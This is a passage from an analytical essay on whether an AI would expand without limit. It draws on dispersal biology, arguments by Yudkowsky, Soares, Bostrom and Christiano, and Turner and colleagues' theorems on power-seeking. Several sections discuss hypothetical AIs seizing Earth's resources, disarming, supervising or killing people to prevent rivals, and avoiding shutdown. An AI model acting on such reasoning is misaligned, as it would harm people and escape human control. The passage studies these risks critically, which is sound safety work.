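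Delgado and colleagues found the same shortfall when they simulated 500 patches, 5% of which lost all their inhabitants in each generation. When only 10% of travellers died, the dispersal rate that evolved filled as many patches as any other rate could have. When 90% died, about a fifth of the young left, and the population would have filled noticeably more patches if more had left. At that death rate, a single owner who wanted every patch occupied would send out more travellers than competing families do.

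## Dispersal without rivals

A single owner who wants to keep every site occupied may have to send out travellers if disasters sometimes empty a site, even without competition or crowding. Biologists call this behaviour *bet-hedging*. An organism spreads its offspring over several places or times so that one bad event does not destroy them all.

A simple example shows the reason. A population has no rivals, every place has unlimited room, and only the weather varies. Good and bad years are equally likely. The numbers in a place triple in a good year and fall to a quarter in a bad one. If the population stays in one place, it dies out, even though the average of 3 and 0.25 is 1.625, which suggests growth of more than half each year.

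### Why the average misleads

Growth multiplies from year to year, so one good year and one bad year together change the numbers by a factor of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. In the long run about half of all years are good. The population therefore loses a quarter of its numbers every two years, which is a yearly factor of √0.75, or about 0.87. This is the *geometric mean* of the two factors. In general, if λ is the growth factor in a random year, the long-run yearly factor is

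G = exp(E[ln λ])

where E stands for the average over years.

Suppose many such populations start with 100 individuals each. After ten years their average size is 100 × 1.625¹⁰, or about 12,800, but the median population has had five good years and five bad ones and has shrunk to 24. A few lucky populations raise the average. One in 1,024 has ten good years in a row and reaches 5.9 million, and these alone account for about 45% of the average.

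Schreiber (2015), in *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty*, reviews the mathematics behind this. For a given average, G is highest when all years are alike, so variation always lowers long-run growth. He illustrates this with the Bay checkerspot, an endangered Californian butterfly that lost two populations in the 1990s. The standard deviation of rainfall was about 50% higher after 1971 than before. In a model fitted to one of these populations, the butterflies at low numbers increased by about 4% a year with rainfall drawn from the earlier years, but declined by about 5% a year with rainfall from the later years.

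### Sharing numbers between places

Now let the population live in two places whose good and bad years come independently, and let it divide its numbers equally between them every year. In a quarter of years both places have a good year, and the total triples. In another quarter both have a bad year, and the total falls to a quarter. In the remaining half, one place has a good year and the other a bad one, and the total grows by 1.625. The long-run factor is

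G = 3^¼ × 1.625^½ × 0.25^¼ ≈ 1.19

The population now grows by 19% a year, although it would die out in either place alone. With more places, the same calculation gives:

| Places | Long-run yearly factor | 100 individuals after ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 550 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 3,600 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 7,600 |
| Very many | 1.63 | 12,800 |

Going from one place to two adds 0.32 to the yearly factor, from two to four adds 0.24, and from four to eight adds 0.11. All places beyond the eighth, however many there are, together add only about 0.08.

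Biologists at first disagreed about what dispersers gain. Kuno (1981), in *Dispersal and the persistence of populations in unstable habitats*, argued that even random dispersal can raise a population's average reproductive rate, and so turn an unstable habitat into an advantage. Metz, de Jong and Klinkhamer (1983), in *What are the advantages of dispersing*, replied that dispersal does not change the average number of offspring. In the example, that number is 1.625 times the number of parents each year, however many places the population uses. Dispersal instead raises the geometric mean, which brings the typical outcome closer to the average.

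Metz and colleagues also found that if dispersers and non-dispersers grow together, the dispersers win in the long run, even if dispersal kills some of them. In the example, suppose that every individual has to travel each year and a share c dies on the way. The yearly factor is then G × (1 − c). With two places, the population keeps growing if fewer than about 16% die, and it does better than a population that stays in one place if fewer than about 27% die. With four places, these limits rise to about 30% and 39%.

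A *sink* is a habitat where a population shrinks unless immigrants arrive. Jansen and Yoshimura (1998) state their surprising result in their title, *Populations can persist in an environment consisting of sink habitats only*. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* applies the idea to migratory birds, which may breed poorly in one habitat for lack of food and die in large numbers during winter in the other.

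Spreading to a second habitat can increase long-run growth even when that habitat is worse on average. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) discusses an example from Jansen and Yoshimura with a risky habitat and a safe one. In the risky habitat, numbers change by a factor of 0.7 in a third of generations and 1.2 in the rest, which is 1.033 on average. In the safe one, they always shrink by 2%. A parent that puts all its offspring in the risky habitat has a geometric mean growth factor of about 1.0027. It does best by sending about 15% of them to the safe habitat, which raises the geometric mean to about 1.0035, a tiny gain that compounds over generations.

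### When bad years come everywhere at once

If a bad year always strikes every place at once, dividing the population makes no difference, and the yearly factor goes back to 0.87 for any number of places. Often, places share the same weather only in some years. In the example, a population split between two places declines if they share the same weather in more than about 54% of years and have independent weather in the rest. For a population spread over very many places, the limit is about 77%.

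A formula for populations that grow continuously makes the limit easier to see. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (2011) gives the long-run growth rate of a population that stays put as μ − σ²/2, where μ is the average growth rate and σ² measures how strongly it fluctuates. If a population instead mixes completely over n similar places, and ρ is the correlation between the fluctuations in any two of them, its growth rate is

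r = μ − (σ²/2) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More places reduce the part of the penalty that is divided by n. The rest, ρσ²/2, remains even if n is enormous.

In an experiment reported in *The inflationary effects of environmental fluctuations ensure the persistence of sink meta-populations*, Gonzalez and Matthews (2007) used dispersal to link populations of *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism, in places where each would have died out alone. The linked populations lasted for many generations when good and bad conditions tended to persist for some time and differed from place to place. When conditions were the same everywhere, the populations rose and fell together and died out much sooner.

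Disasters that strike neighbouring patches together can also change how far it is worth going. *Spatially correlated extinctions select for less emigration but larger dispersal distances* (Fronhofer and colleagues, 2013) examines this in the spider mite, a tiny plant pest. Under such extinctions, selection favoured mites that left less often but travelled farther, since a short journey is of little use if the same disaster reaches the destination.

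However, a shared change in the weather may be bad in only some places. *Effects of Landscape Compositional Heterogeneity and Spatial Autocorrelation on Environmental Niche* (Tardanico and Hovestadt, 2025) simulated 400 patches whose temperatures all rose or fell by the same amount each year, though some patches started warmer than others. A year that was too hot for a lineage in a warm patch could therefore suit the same lineage in a cool one. The simulation covered 14 scenarios, each run on 30 landscapes for 10,000 time steps. The dispersal that emerged balanced the benefit of hedging against bad years with the risk of landing somewhere unsuitable.

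If places differ but never change, like the meadow and the stony slope, only the second of these risks remains. Suppose numbers are multiplied each year by 1.5 in one place and by 0.3 in another. A population that stays in the first place thrives, while one that divides itself equally between the two every year shrinks by 10% a year and dies out. Kirkland, Li and Schreiber (2006) proved in *On the evolution of dispersal in patchy landscapes* that in some unchanging landscapes, a population with no competitors goes extinct if the share that leaves each patch exceeds a critical value.

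### Variability and kin competition together

Real organisms face crowding, relatives and bad years together, so it is hard to tell from their dispersal which of these caused it. Lakovic, Poethke and Hovestadt (2015), in *Dispersal Timing*, could vary the causes separately in a simulation of insect-like organisms. They used either 1,000 patches with room for about 10 adults each or 100 patches with room for about 100 each. Adults had two offspring on average, and between 0.1% and 50% of dispersers died. In the variable version, each patch's capacity fluctuated from year to year with a standard deviation as large as its mean. Each simulation ran for 7,000 generations, and they repeated every setting 15 times.

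When Lakovic and colleagues removed the fluctuations, the organisms in small patches evolved only slightly or moderately less dispersal. Competition among relatives, the cause Hamilton and May had identified, was enough to keep them dispersing. Dispersal fell much more in large patches, especially when the death rate of travellers was intermediate. One parent's offspring are a small share of the population in a large patch, so the fluctuations had been the main cause of dispersal there.

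This is weaker evidence for bet-hedging than it may seem, because patches in the simulation had limited room, so a traveller could also gain by reaching one with fewer competitors than its home. In the simulated landscapes of *Seed dispersal as a search strategy* (Treep, de Jager and colleagues, 2021), highly unpredictable habitat favoured plants that scattered their seeds widely. But no pattern of scattering reached such habitat more often than another, and the plants gained only by keeping their seeds from competing with one another. The clearest case for spreading without rivals therefore rests mainly on the mathematics and on experiments like the one with *Paramecium*.

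### Animals that stop at enough

An animal can acquire more by spreading, but it can also stay where it is and eat more or hold more land. Many animals take much less than they could.

The ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished two kinds of feeder in *Theory of Feeding Strategies* (1971). An *energy maximiser* leaves more offspring the more food it gathers, so it does best to gather as much as it can in the time available. A *time minimiser* needs a certain amount of food and gains little from more, so it does best to gather that amount quickly and spend the rest of the day on something else, such as courtship or watching for predators.

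Suppose two birds can each gather 20 kilojoules of food an hour, and the day has ten hours of light. One is an energy maximiser, which feeds all day and gets 200 kilojoules. The other is a time minimiser, which needs 100 kilojoules and stops after five hours. If food becomes twice as easy to find, the energy maximiser still feeds all day and gets 400 kilojoules, while the time minimiser still gets 100 and stops after two and a half hours.

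The time minimiser resembles an agent with a satiable goal, but only for food. It stops eating because another hour of courtship or vigilance now adds more to its expected number of offspring than another hour of feeding, and more offspring would still be an improvement. Similarly, an AI might stop building power stations because it had all the electricity it could use, and put the effort into acquiring processors.

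An animal that holds land must also keep others out. Jerram Brown argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964) that birds should defend a territory only where the benefits of exclusive use outweigh the time, energy and risk of defending it. Suppose a bird's first hectare yields 100 kilojoules of useful food a day, the second 60, the third 30 and the fourth 10, and keeping intruders off each hectare takes 40 kilojoules a day. The bird should defend two hectares. If more intruders arrive and defence takes 70 kilojoules per hectare, it should defend only one, and if defence takes more than 100, it should give up the territory.

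A few rivals therefore give the bird a reason to defend land, but a crowd of them makes defending it take more effort than it is worth. Without any rivals, the bird could feed on all four hectares and would have no reason to defend them, unless it needed to prepare for rivals that might come later. Brown's rule covers only exclusive control, so it doesn't predict how much land a lone animal would use. That depends on how much the animal gains from each further hectare and how much effort it takes to work it.

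### What carries over to an agent that plans

Natural selection explains which lineages survived, but not what any agent wants. A plant with winged seeds has no wish to survive a drought. It inherited them from ancestors that scattered their seeds, while many plants that didn't scatter theirs left no living descendants. An AI without ancestors selected for spreading would need its own reason to spread.

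Biologists also judge a lineage's fitness by its number of descendants, or by some measure of their long-run growth, so a lineage with more always counts as fitter. Because the models assume that more is always better, it would be circular to infer from them that every successful agent must want more. An AI's utility function, unlike a lineage's fitness, can be flat beyond some point.

The rule about the geometric mean doesn't carry over automatically either. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible, and values each one equally, would compare averages. In the example with good and bad years, the average is 1.625 for both one place and two, so the agent would be indifferent between them. If even a few copies were lost in transit, it would keep them all in one place and almost certainly end up with none. An agent with logarithmic utility would spread, because maximising the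 average logarithm of its numbers is the same as maximising their geometric mean. Selection favours lineages that behave as if they had logarithmic utility, but a designer or a training process might produce either kind of agent.

An agent that only needs to last cares instead about the probability of losing everything. Spreading usually reduces that probability, but the geometric mean growth factor is an imperfect guide to it. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals that all had a geometric mean of about 0.775 per generation and so were bound to die out. In one set of 10,000 runs, numbers changed by a factor of either 0.8 or 0.75 each generation, and in another by either 0.5 or 1.2. After about 15 generations, more of the more variable populations were still alive, because some had a run of good luck. An agent in slow decline that wants to hold out as long as possible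 may therefore do better to take risks, although steadiness helps an agent whose prospects are good.

Foresight also gives a planning agent options that a seed lacks. The agent can inspect a destination before sending anything there, or leave when it sees a flood coming. It may be able to stay and build a better wall. These options make blind spreading less useful, though none of them protects against a disaster that the agent failed to foresee.

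The remaining reason to spread, protection against local disasters, does apply to any agent with something to preserve. Suppose the archive faces greater dangers than before, and each year a fire or flood has a 1% chance of destroying any given site. The AI can rebuild a lost site within the year as long as another site still holds a copy. The middle column of the table assumes that disasters strike each site independently. The last column adds a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that destroys every site at once.

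| Sites | Chance of lasting a century, local disasters only | Chance with shared disasters as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 90.5% |
| 4 | Over 99.9999% | 90.5% |

The second site makes an enormous difference, even if the AI has no rivals, no inherited urge to expand and no wish to grow. The third adds about one percentage point. If some disasters can strike every site at once, a fourth or even a thousandth site of the same kind would add almost nothing.

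To do better, the AI would need a site that the shared disaster could not reach, perhaps on another continent or, for the worst disasters, another planet. Like the spider mites, it would have reason to spread farther rather than in greater numbers. Ivliev's few backups near other stars follow the same logic.

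## Whether a satisfied agent would stop

Two or three well-separated sites give the AI with the archive almost all the safety it can get, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would stop there. In the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI with modest-looking goals would still want the rest of the universe if one of its many goals were impossible to satisfy fully, if it could never be certain that it had succeeded, or if it had something to defend against others who might arrive later.

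### One goal that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall. People will fight for oxygen when they lack it, but hardly anyone keeps stockpiling canisters of it once they have enough. Most people would, however, take more wealth or make the world better if doing so were easy. Similarly, an AI might satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power station and still have a use for all other resources.

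Suppose the AI's utility rises to 1 as it acquires the ten units of resources that the archive needs, and more units don't help the archive. The AI also slightly values calculating digits of pi, which adds 0.001 to its utility for each tenfold increase in resources. Its utility is 1.001 with ten units and 1.006 with a million. It takes the extra units if it can get them without sacrifice or risk. But if failure would leave it with a utility of 0, it accepts at most a 0.5% chance of failure to get them.

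Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems are likely to have at least one such wish. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines that training produces a utility function with a hundred unplanned pieces, and expects that at least one of them could always be satisfied slightly better with slightly more energy. Even if each piece had only an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was would be 99.4%.

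But the same arithmetic applies to pieces that count against expansion. If each piece also had a 5% chance of being a dislike of using resources, disturbing things or taking on upkeep, the AI would almost certainly have at least one such dislike. Suppose the AI with the faint wish for digits of pi also loses 0.00001 of utility for each unit it controls. It then stops at about 43 units, because another unit would lower its utility more than the extra digits would raise it. A sum that includes an insatiable goal is therefore insatiable only if nothing else in the sum grows fast enough to cancel that goal.

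Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that dislikes would stop an AI that wants more only if they ruled out every way of getting it. An AI that hated disturbing forests would still mine asteroids. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a mix of accidental scruples will hold an AI back, but a general dislike of using resources would rule out asteroids as well as forests.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* also describes asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would let a reliable, friendly genie wipe out malaria. It suggests that someone who seems content may never have had an easy way to change the world. The example shows that people can have preferences they don't act on because of the effort required, but it doesn't show that those preferences are insatiable, because wiping out malaria is a task with an end.

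On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument about sums simplifies a deeper reason that is harder to convey. They think a mind can plan more simply and stably by pushing the world in some direction than by pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would not be simpler to build.

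This is a prediction about what training will produce, and it could be right even if the argument about sums fails. Stockfish only partly supports it. The program is relentless within the game but doesn't try to get a faster computer, so we can't infer from its persistence how broad its goals are.

### How little it would take to spare people

An AI that expanded without limit might still leave people alone if sparing them meant giving up only a tiny part of what it could have. Yudkowsky calculated that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose that share of the sunlight. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford $77 but would still need a reason to give it away, and the AI would likewise need a reason to leave the gap.

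The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar figure but drew the opposite conclusion. He was replying to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, which made the same point as his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that an indifferent AI could take Earth's energy as well as the Sun's. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might also delay the AI's growth by about a month, which would also be a very small loss.

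Christiano argued that so few resources are at stake that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more to protect the environment, help aliens or respect gods they do not believe in. He could not see how anyone could be confident that an AI would lack every such preference, given how messily minds acquire them.

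In the pi example, if people hold a billionth of everything the AI can reach, taking that last billionth adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ to its utility, so a preference for sparing them worth a trillionth would be enough to stop it. Even if the AI valued resources in strict proportion, with everything in reach worth 1, a preference worth slightly more than a billionth would be enough. The larger the Solar System is compared with what people hold, the weaker the preference needed to spare them, though Yudkowsky is right that its size alone gives the AI no reason to spare anyone.

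Soares answered that he had been writing only about an AI that did not care at all. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counted as killing the humans. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, develops this answer. There, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". The AI's other preferences would probably distort this one, much as people who love nature might still want to rid it of agonising parasites. The phrase can also be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s.

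These examples are a serious objection to the hope that an AI that cares a little about people would give them a good future. They are a weaker objection to the hope that it would leave people alone, because it could respect a boundary around Earth without understanding what people want. No one knows whether training would produce such restraint. Even Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, mainly because AI systems might fight one another, kill people during the takeover while the AIs were still weak, or have other preferences that conflicted with human survival.

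Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start from Earth, and might ruin it on the way. They compare our position to that of chimpanzees, whose habitat shrinks because humans want land and wood, although few people wish them harm. The comparison is imperfect because the people who clear a forest and the people who want to save it are often different. It doesn't show what a single agent would do if it wanted both to use the forest and to save it, and the forest were a billionth of its land.

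An AI that prefers to leave others alone has a reason to spare Earth and perhaps its sunlight, but no reason to leave an empty galaxy untouched. It would have one only if it also preferred to limit its resource use, effort or disturbance even where nobody lives.

### An agent that is never sure

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI might expand even if all its goals were satiable, because it could never be completely certain that it had reached them. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After the millionth, it keeps going in case it has miscounted. If its designers ask for exactly a million instead, it stops there, because one more would spoil the result. But like his AI with 32 paperclips, it keeps checking, and it builds ever more computers to look for some obscure way in which it might have failed. Accepting any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000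 doesn't help, since the AI can still doubt that its total is within the range.

The argument rests on a sound principle about evidence. Bostrom wrote that a sensible agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, in a passage that IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes in a critical summary of the book. The agent's memories can be false and its sensors can break. If another check removes even a trillionth of the doubt and has no drawback, an agent with no other goal should carry it out.

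The weak point is the assumption that there is no drawback. Suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure that it has exactly a million good paperclips, and its goal is to still have them at the end of the century. A large expansion would remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt, but with probability e it would spoil the goal, perhaps through an accident or because people fought back. The expansion is worthwhile only if

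(1 − e) × 0.9999999 > 0.999999

which means that e must be below about 0.9 in a million. The AI would need to be extraordinarily confident that building mines, rockets and computers on a vast scale would not damage what it already had.

The principle behind the argument from doubt also supports this objection, because an agent that never assigns zero probability to having failed should never assign zero probability to ruining its success by expanding. Suppose each round of expansion removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If a round has a one in ten million chance of spoiling the goal, the AI stops after one round. At one in a billion it stops after three, and at one in a trillion, after six. The AI would keep expanding forever only if the risk from each round fell as fast as the doubt.

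That could happen, since an AI may get better at expanding safely. Six rounds could also be enough to use up a planet. The calculation therefore shows that doubt does not always lead to unlimited expansion, but it does not show that the AI would stop at a modest size. It is most reassuring when people could still defeat the AI, because their resistance alone would make e much larger than one in a million.

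More hardware may also do little to resolve some doubts. Bostrom's AI is unsure whether it hallucinated the paperclips. If its memory is faulty, a thousand new computers will not resolve this doubt as long as the same memory records their answer. An independent system could help, but it might not need to be any bigger than the first.

The argument from doubt also depends on how the goal is worded. It is strongest if the AI only has to have made at least a million paperclips at some point, because nothing it does later can undo a success. A deadline weakens the argument. If the AI must make the paperclips by midnight, recounting them afterwards is useless because it is too late to make more. The AI could still doubt its clock, but a few more clocks would remove most of that doubt.

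IEET's summary expresses unease about how to judge such remote possibilities. It allows that the outlandish ones may or may not become probable with an advanced AI. In principle, an agent that maximises expected utility would weigh remote possibilities on both sides in proportion to their probability. In practice, nobody knows how an AI would estimate a one in a billion chance that it was mistaken, or whether its estimate would be accurate.

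### The AI that wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis

In a famous version of the worry, an AI takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Writers usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, though the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly" comes from him. In Bostrom's version, the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who had wanted to know the answer.

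On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

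The search for the proof also stayed within ordinary limits. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account that describes months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the search took, a complaint Grey Enlightenment makes in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), but it was at most what one company could supply. Checking the proof took much less computing. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running the checks on university servers. On 25 November a group that included Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

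So the goal in Minsky's example did not require a planet's resources. The checks also show how few resources an agent needs to remove doubt. If each checker had a one in a thousand chance of missing an error, and their mistakes were independent, all six would miss it only once in 10¹⁸ cases. Their mistakes are not fully independent, since all six would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed that separately by using two tools to compare what the code proved with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. This different kind of check removed more doubt than a much larger computer would have.

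Claude's good conduct while working on the proof is still weak evidence of what the unconstrained maximiser that Minsky and Bostrom had in mind would have done with the same task. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the work, and Claude had no control over Anthropic's data centres. Nobody had made the hypothesis Claude's only final goal and left it free to act.

Such a maximiser would also have had to decide whether to expand before it had a proof. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the available computers were enough, or whether a proof existed at all. An AI that had searched for years without success would have been an unsatisfied agent with a real use for more hardware, and the possibility that a little more would be enough could have kept it expanding indefinitely. Once it had the proof, it could still have run a seventh checker, and then an eighth. The mathematicians stopped because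 they were confident and had other things to do, but an agent with no other goal would stop only when the next check was more likely to do harm than good.

### Defence against rivals who may come later

Even an AI that was certain of its success might want to protect it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares only about one car being red. It could use some energy to make sure of the colour, and far more on defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. The need for vast defences comes from the possibility that someone might repaint the car. Rust and fading only require maintenance, and spreading out to guard against natural disasters soon brings little further benefit.

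People would be the nearest potential threat. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that taking people apart would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them from building a second superintelligence. Christiano thought this plausible for a weak AI, but he thought a powerful one could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter noted that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive. If these estimates are right, fear of a second superintelligence explains why an AI might disarm or supervise people, but not why a strong one would need to kill them or take everything they have.

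Distant aliens are harder to plan for, because the AI can't supervise them and doesn't know how strong they are. Unlike a flood, a rival may have been gathering resources for millions of years, and whichever side has more may win, so no fixed amount of defence is certain to be enough. An AI could therefore want ever more resources for defence, even if its goal can be fully satisfied.

But this need exists only if a rival might come. Let p be the chance that one arrives, L the utility that a given defence would then save, and c the utility the AI gives up to build it. The defence is worth building if pL is greater than c. When p is 0, even a small c is too much. The possibility of a rival therefore drives the expansion, even if none ever arrives, and the argument has no force when no rival can appear.

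Yudkowsky and Soares were not trying to exclude competition, and an AI's reason for taking the Earth hardly matters to a forecast. A real AI also could not easily be sure that it would never face a rival, so it will probably always have some reason to prepare for one. How much it prepares depends on how likely it thinks a rival is and how much its defences would help.

The defences could also become a threat to the AI that built them. Guarding a large volume of space requires outposts that can act without waiting years for orders, and each outpost needs an AI capable of fighting a superintelligence. Bostrom's singleton already had reason to worry about threats from within. If a new outpost is more likely to turn against the AI than to save it from an outsider, an AI that cares only about safety should not build it.

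## Theorems about agents with randomly drawn goals

Each argument so far has started from a particular goal, such as preserving an archive or making a million paperclips. Nobody knows which goals an advanced AI would have, so several researchers have asked what an agent would do under most possible goals. They draw the agent's goal at random and work out how often the resulting agent chooses to gain resources or options. If nearly every such agent did, one could predict expansion without knowing the AI's goal.

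### Two outcomes or eight

Suppose an AI can bring about either of two outcomes with its present resources, or any of eight, including those two, if it also takes the empty valley next door. There are no other agents. The utility that the AI's goal gives each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the AI loses nothing by taking the valley, taking it is strictly better whenever the AI's favourite outcome is one of the six new ones. Each of the eight outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so this holds for 6/8, or 75%, of goals. With the other 25%, the AI can already get its favourite outcome and gains nothing from the valley.

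Now suppose that taking the valley costs c in utility. It pays only if the best new outcome beats the best present one by more than c. The share of goals for which this happens is

∫ 2x [1 − (x + c)⁶] dx, with x running from 0 to 1 − c

Here x is the utility of the better of the two present outcomes, 2x is its probability density, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the six new outcomes is worth more than x + c. The share is about 59% if c = 0.1 and about 33% if c = 0.3. The table adds two variations.

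| Outcomes before and after expanding | Free | Cost of 0.1 | Cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 8 | 75% | 59% | 33% |
| 2, then a practically unlimited number | 100% | 81% | 49% |
| 8, then 32 | 75% | 31% | 4% |

Even unlimited options would not make expansion worthwhile for every agent. The better of two random outcomes is worth more than 0.7 about half the time, and an agent that already has such an outcome can't gain as much as 0.3 from any other. In the bottom row, the AI starts with eight outcomes, and the best of them is usually so good that a cost of 0.1 makes expansion not worthwhile under more than two thirds of goals. Most goals can therefore favour expansion when it is free but not when it has a small cost.

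### Power as the average of what an agent could achieve

These percentages depend on drawing utilities evenly and independently. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results without this assumption. It specifies the environment and lets the goal vary, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the agent in the Bit Universe a particular utility function.

The agents' environment is a Markov decision process, like Russell's model of the coffee robot, with a finite number of states and actions. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how patient the agent is. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. V*(s, γ) is this highest expected total when the agent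 starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They measure it by averaging over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change that it is already in state s, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent in a permanent shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it will ever be in. A very patient agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can choose among eight has a POWER of 8/9.

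The measure depends on D, and for some distributions shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its *permutations*, the versions that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room where it can stay at A or at B. The rewards 5, 3 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so a patient agent would enter the room in four of the six cases.

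A statement holds for *most* reward functions, in their sense, if, whatever rewards one starts with, it is true for at least as many permutations of those rewards as its opposite is. They write this as ≥most and apply it to distributions of reward functions in the same way.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Each policy produces a pattern of visits, in which the agent visits some states more than others. Let F(s) be the set of patterns the agent can produce from state s. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(s′) into a pattern in F(s). In the example, the room's set contains a copy of shutdown's set, because exchanging the labels "shutdown" and "A" turns staying shut down into staying at A. Two of the paper's main results are as follows.

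1. States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. If the patterns available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

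The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room best instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with a different one that favours the room, and some that favour the room are left over. The proofs need no assumption about which rewards are likely, but they do count each permutation equally.

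Another theorem in the paper covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. They tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities, under a similar condition about copies. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost stays in one "game over" state for ever, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

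### From keeping options to taking resources

None of these results is about land, metal or energy. Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but they say this is an extrapolation from what they proved. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the theorems do not establish that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems will inevitably seek power.

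The conjecture is plausible if more resources let an agent do everything it could do before and more, so that the valley offers a copy of every option at the present site. But an agent that could take the valley tomorrow already has the valley's options today. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can certainly get from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.999, the difference is at most 0.001. A patient AI that could take the valley at any time, and give it up again, therefore has almost as much POWER before taking it as afterwards.

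An agent with rivals could lose the option of entering the valley by waiting, because someone else might take it first. A lone agent loses the option only if the resource itself is perishable, like a star that burns out. Wanting to keep its options open therefore gives a lone AI a strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown, but a much weaker reason to hurry into the valley. It would still go if its favourite outcome required the valley.

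The action that gives an agent more power can also be a slower way to reach its goal. In an example in the paper's appendix, one action gives access to three final states, and another leads more directly to two of them. The first gives a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. The second is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the agent's favourite final state is usually one of the two that both actions can reach.

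### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards arriving step by step. In this framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of at least three final outcomes. From a given position, the agent can achieve any of a set of *lotteries*, each of which gives every outcome a probability.

Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Three conditions govern the draw of its utilities. Every permutation of a set of utilities is equally likely, no range of utilities has zero probability, and the agent almost surely cares about something. Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for any ranking of positions. When a random agent chooses between two positions that the ranking covers, the ranking is

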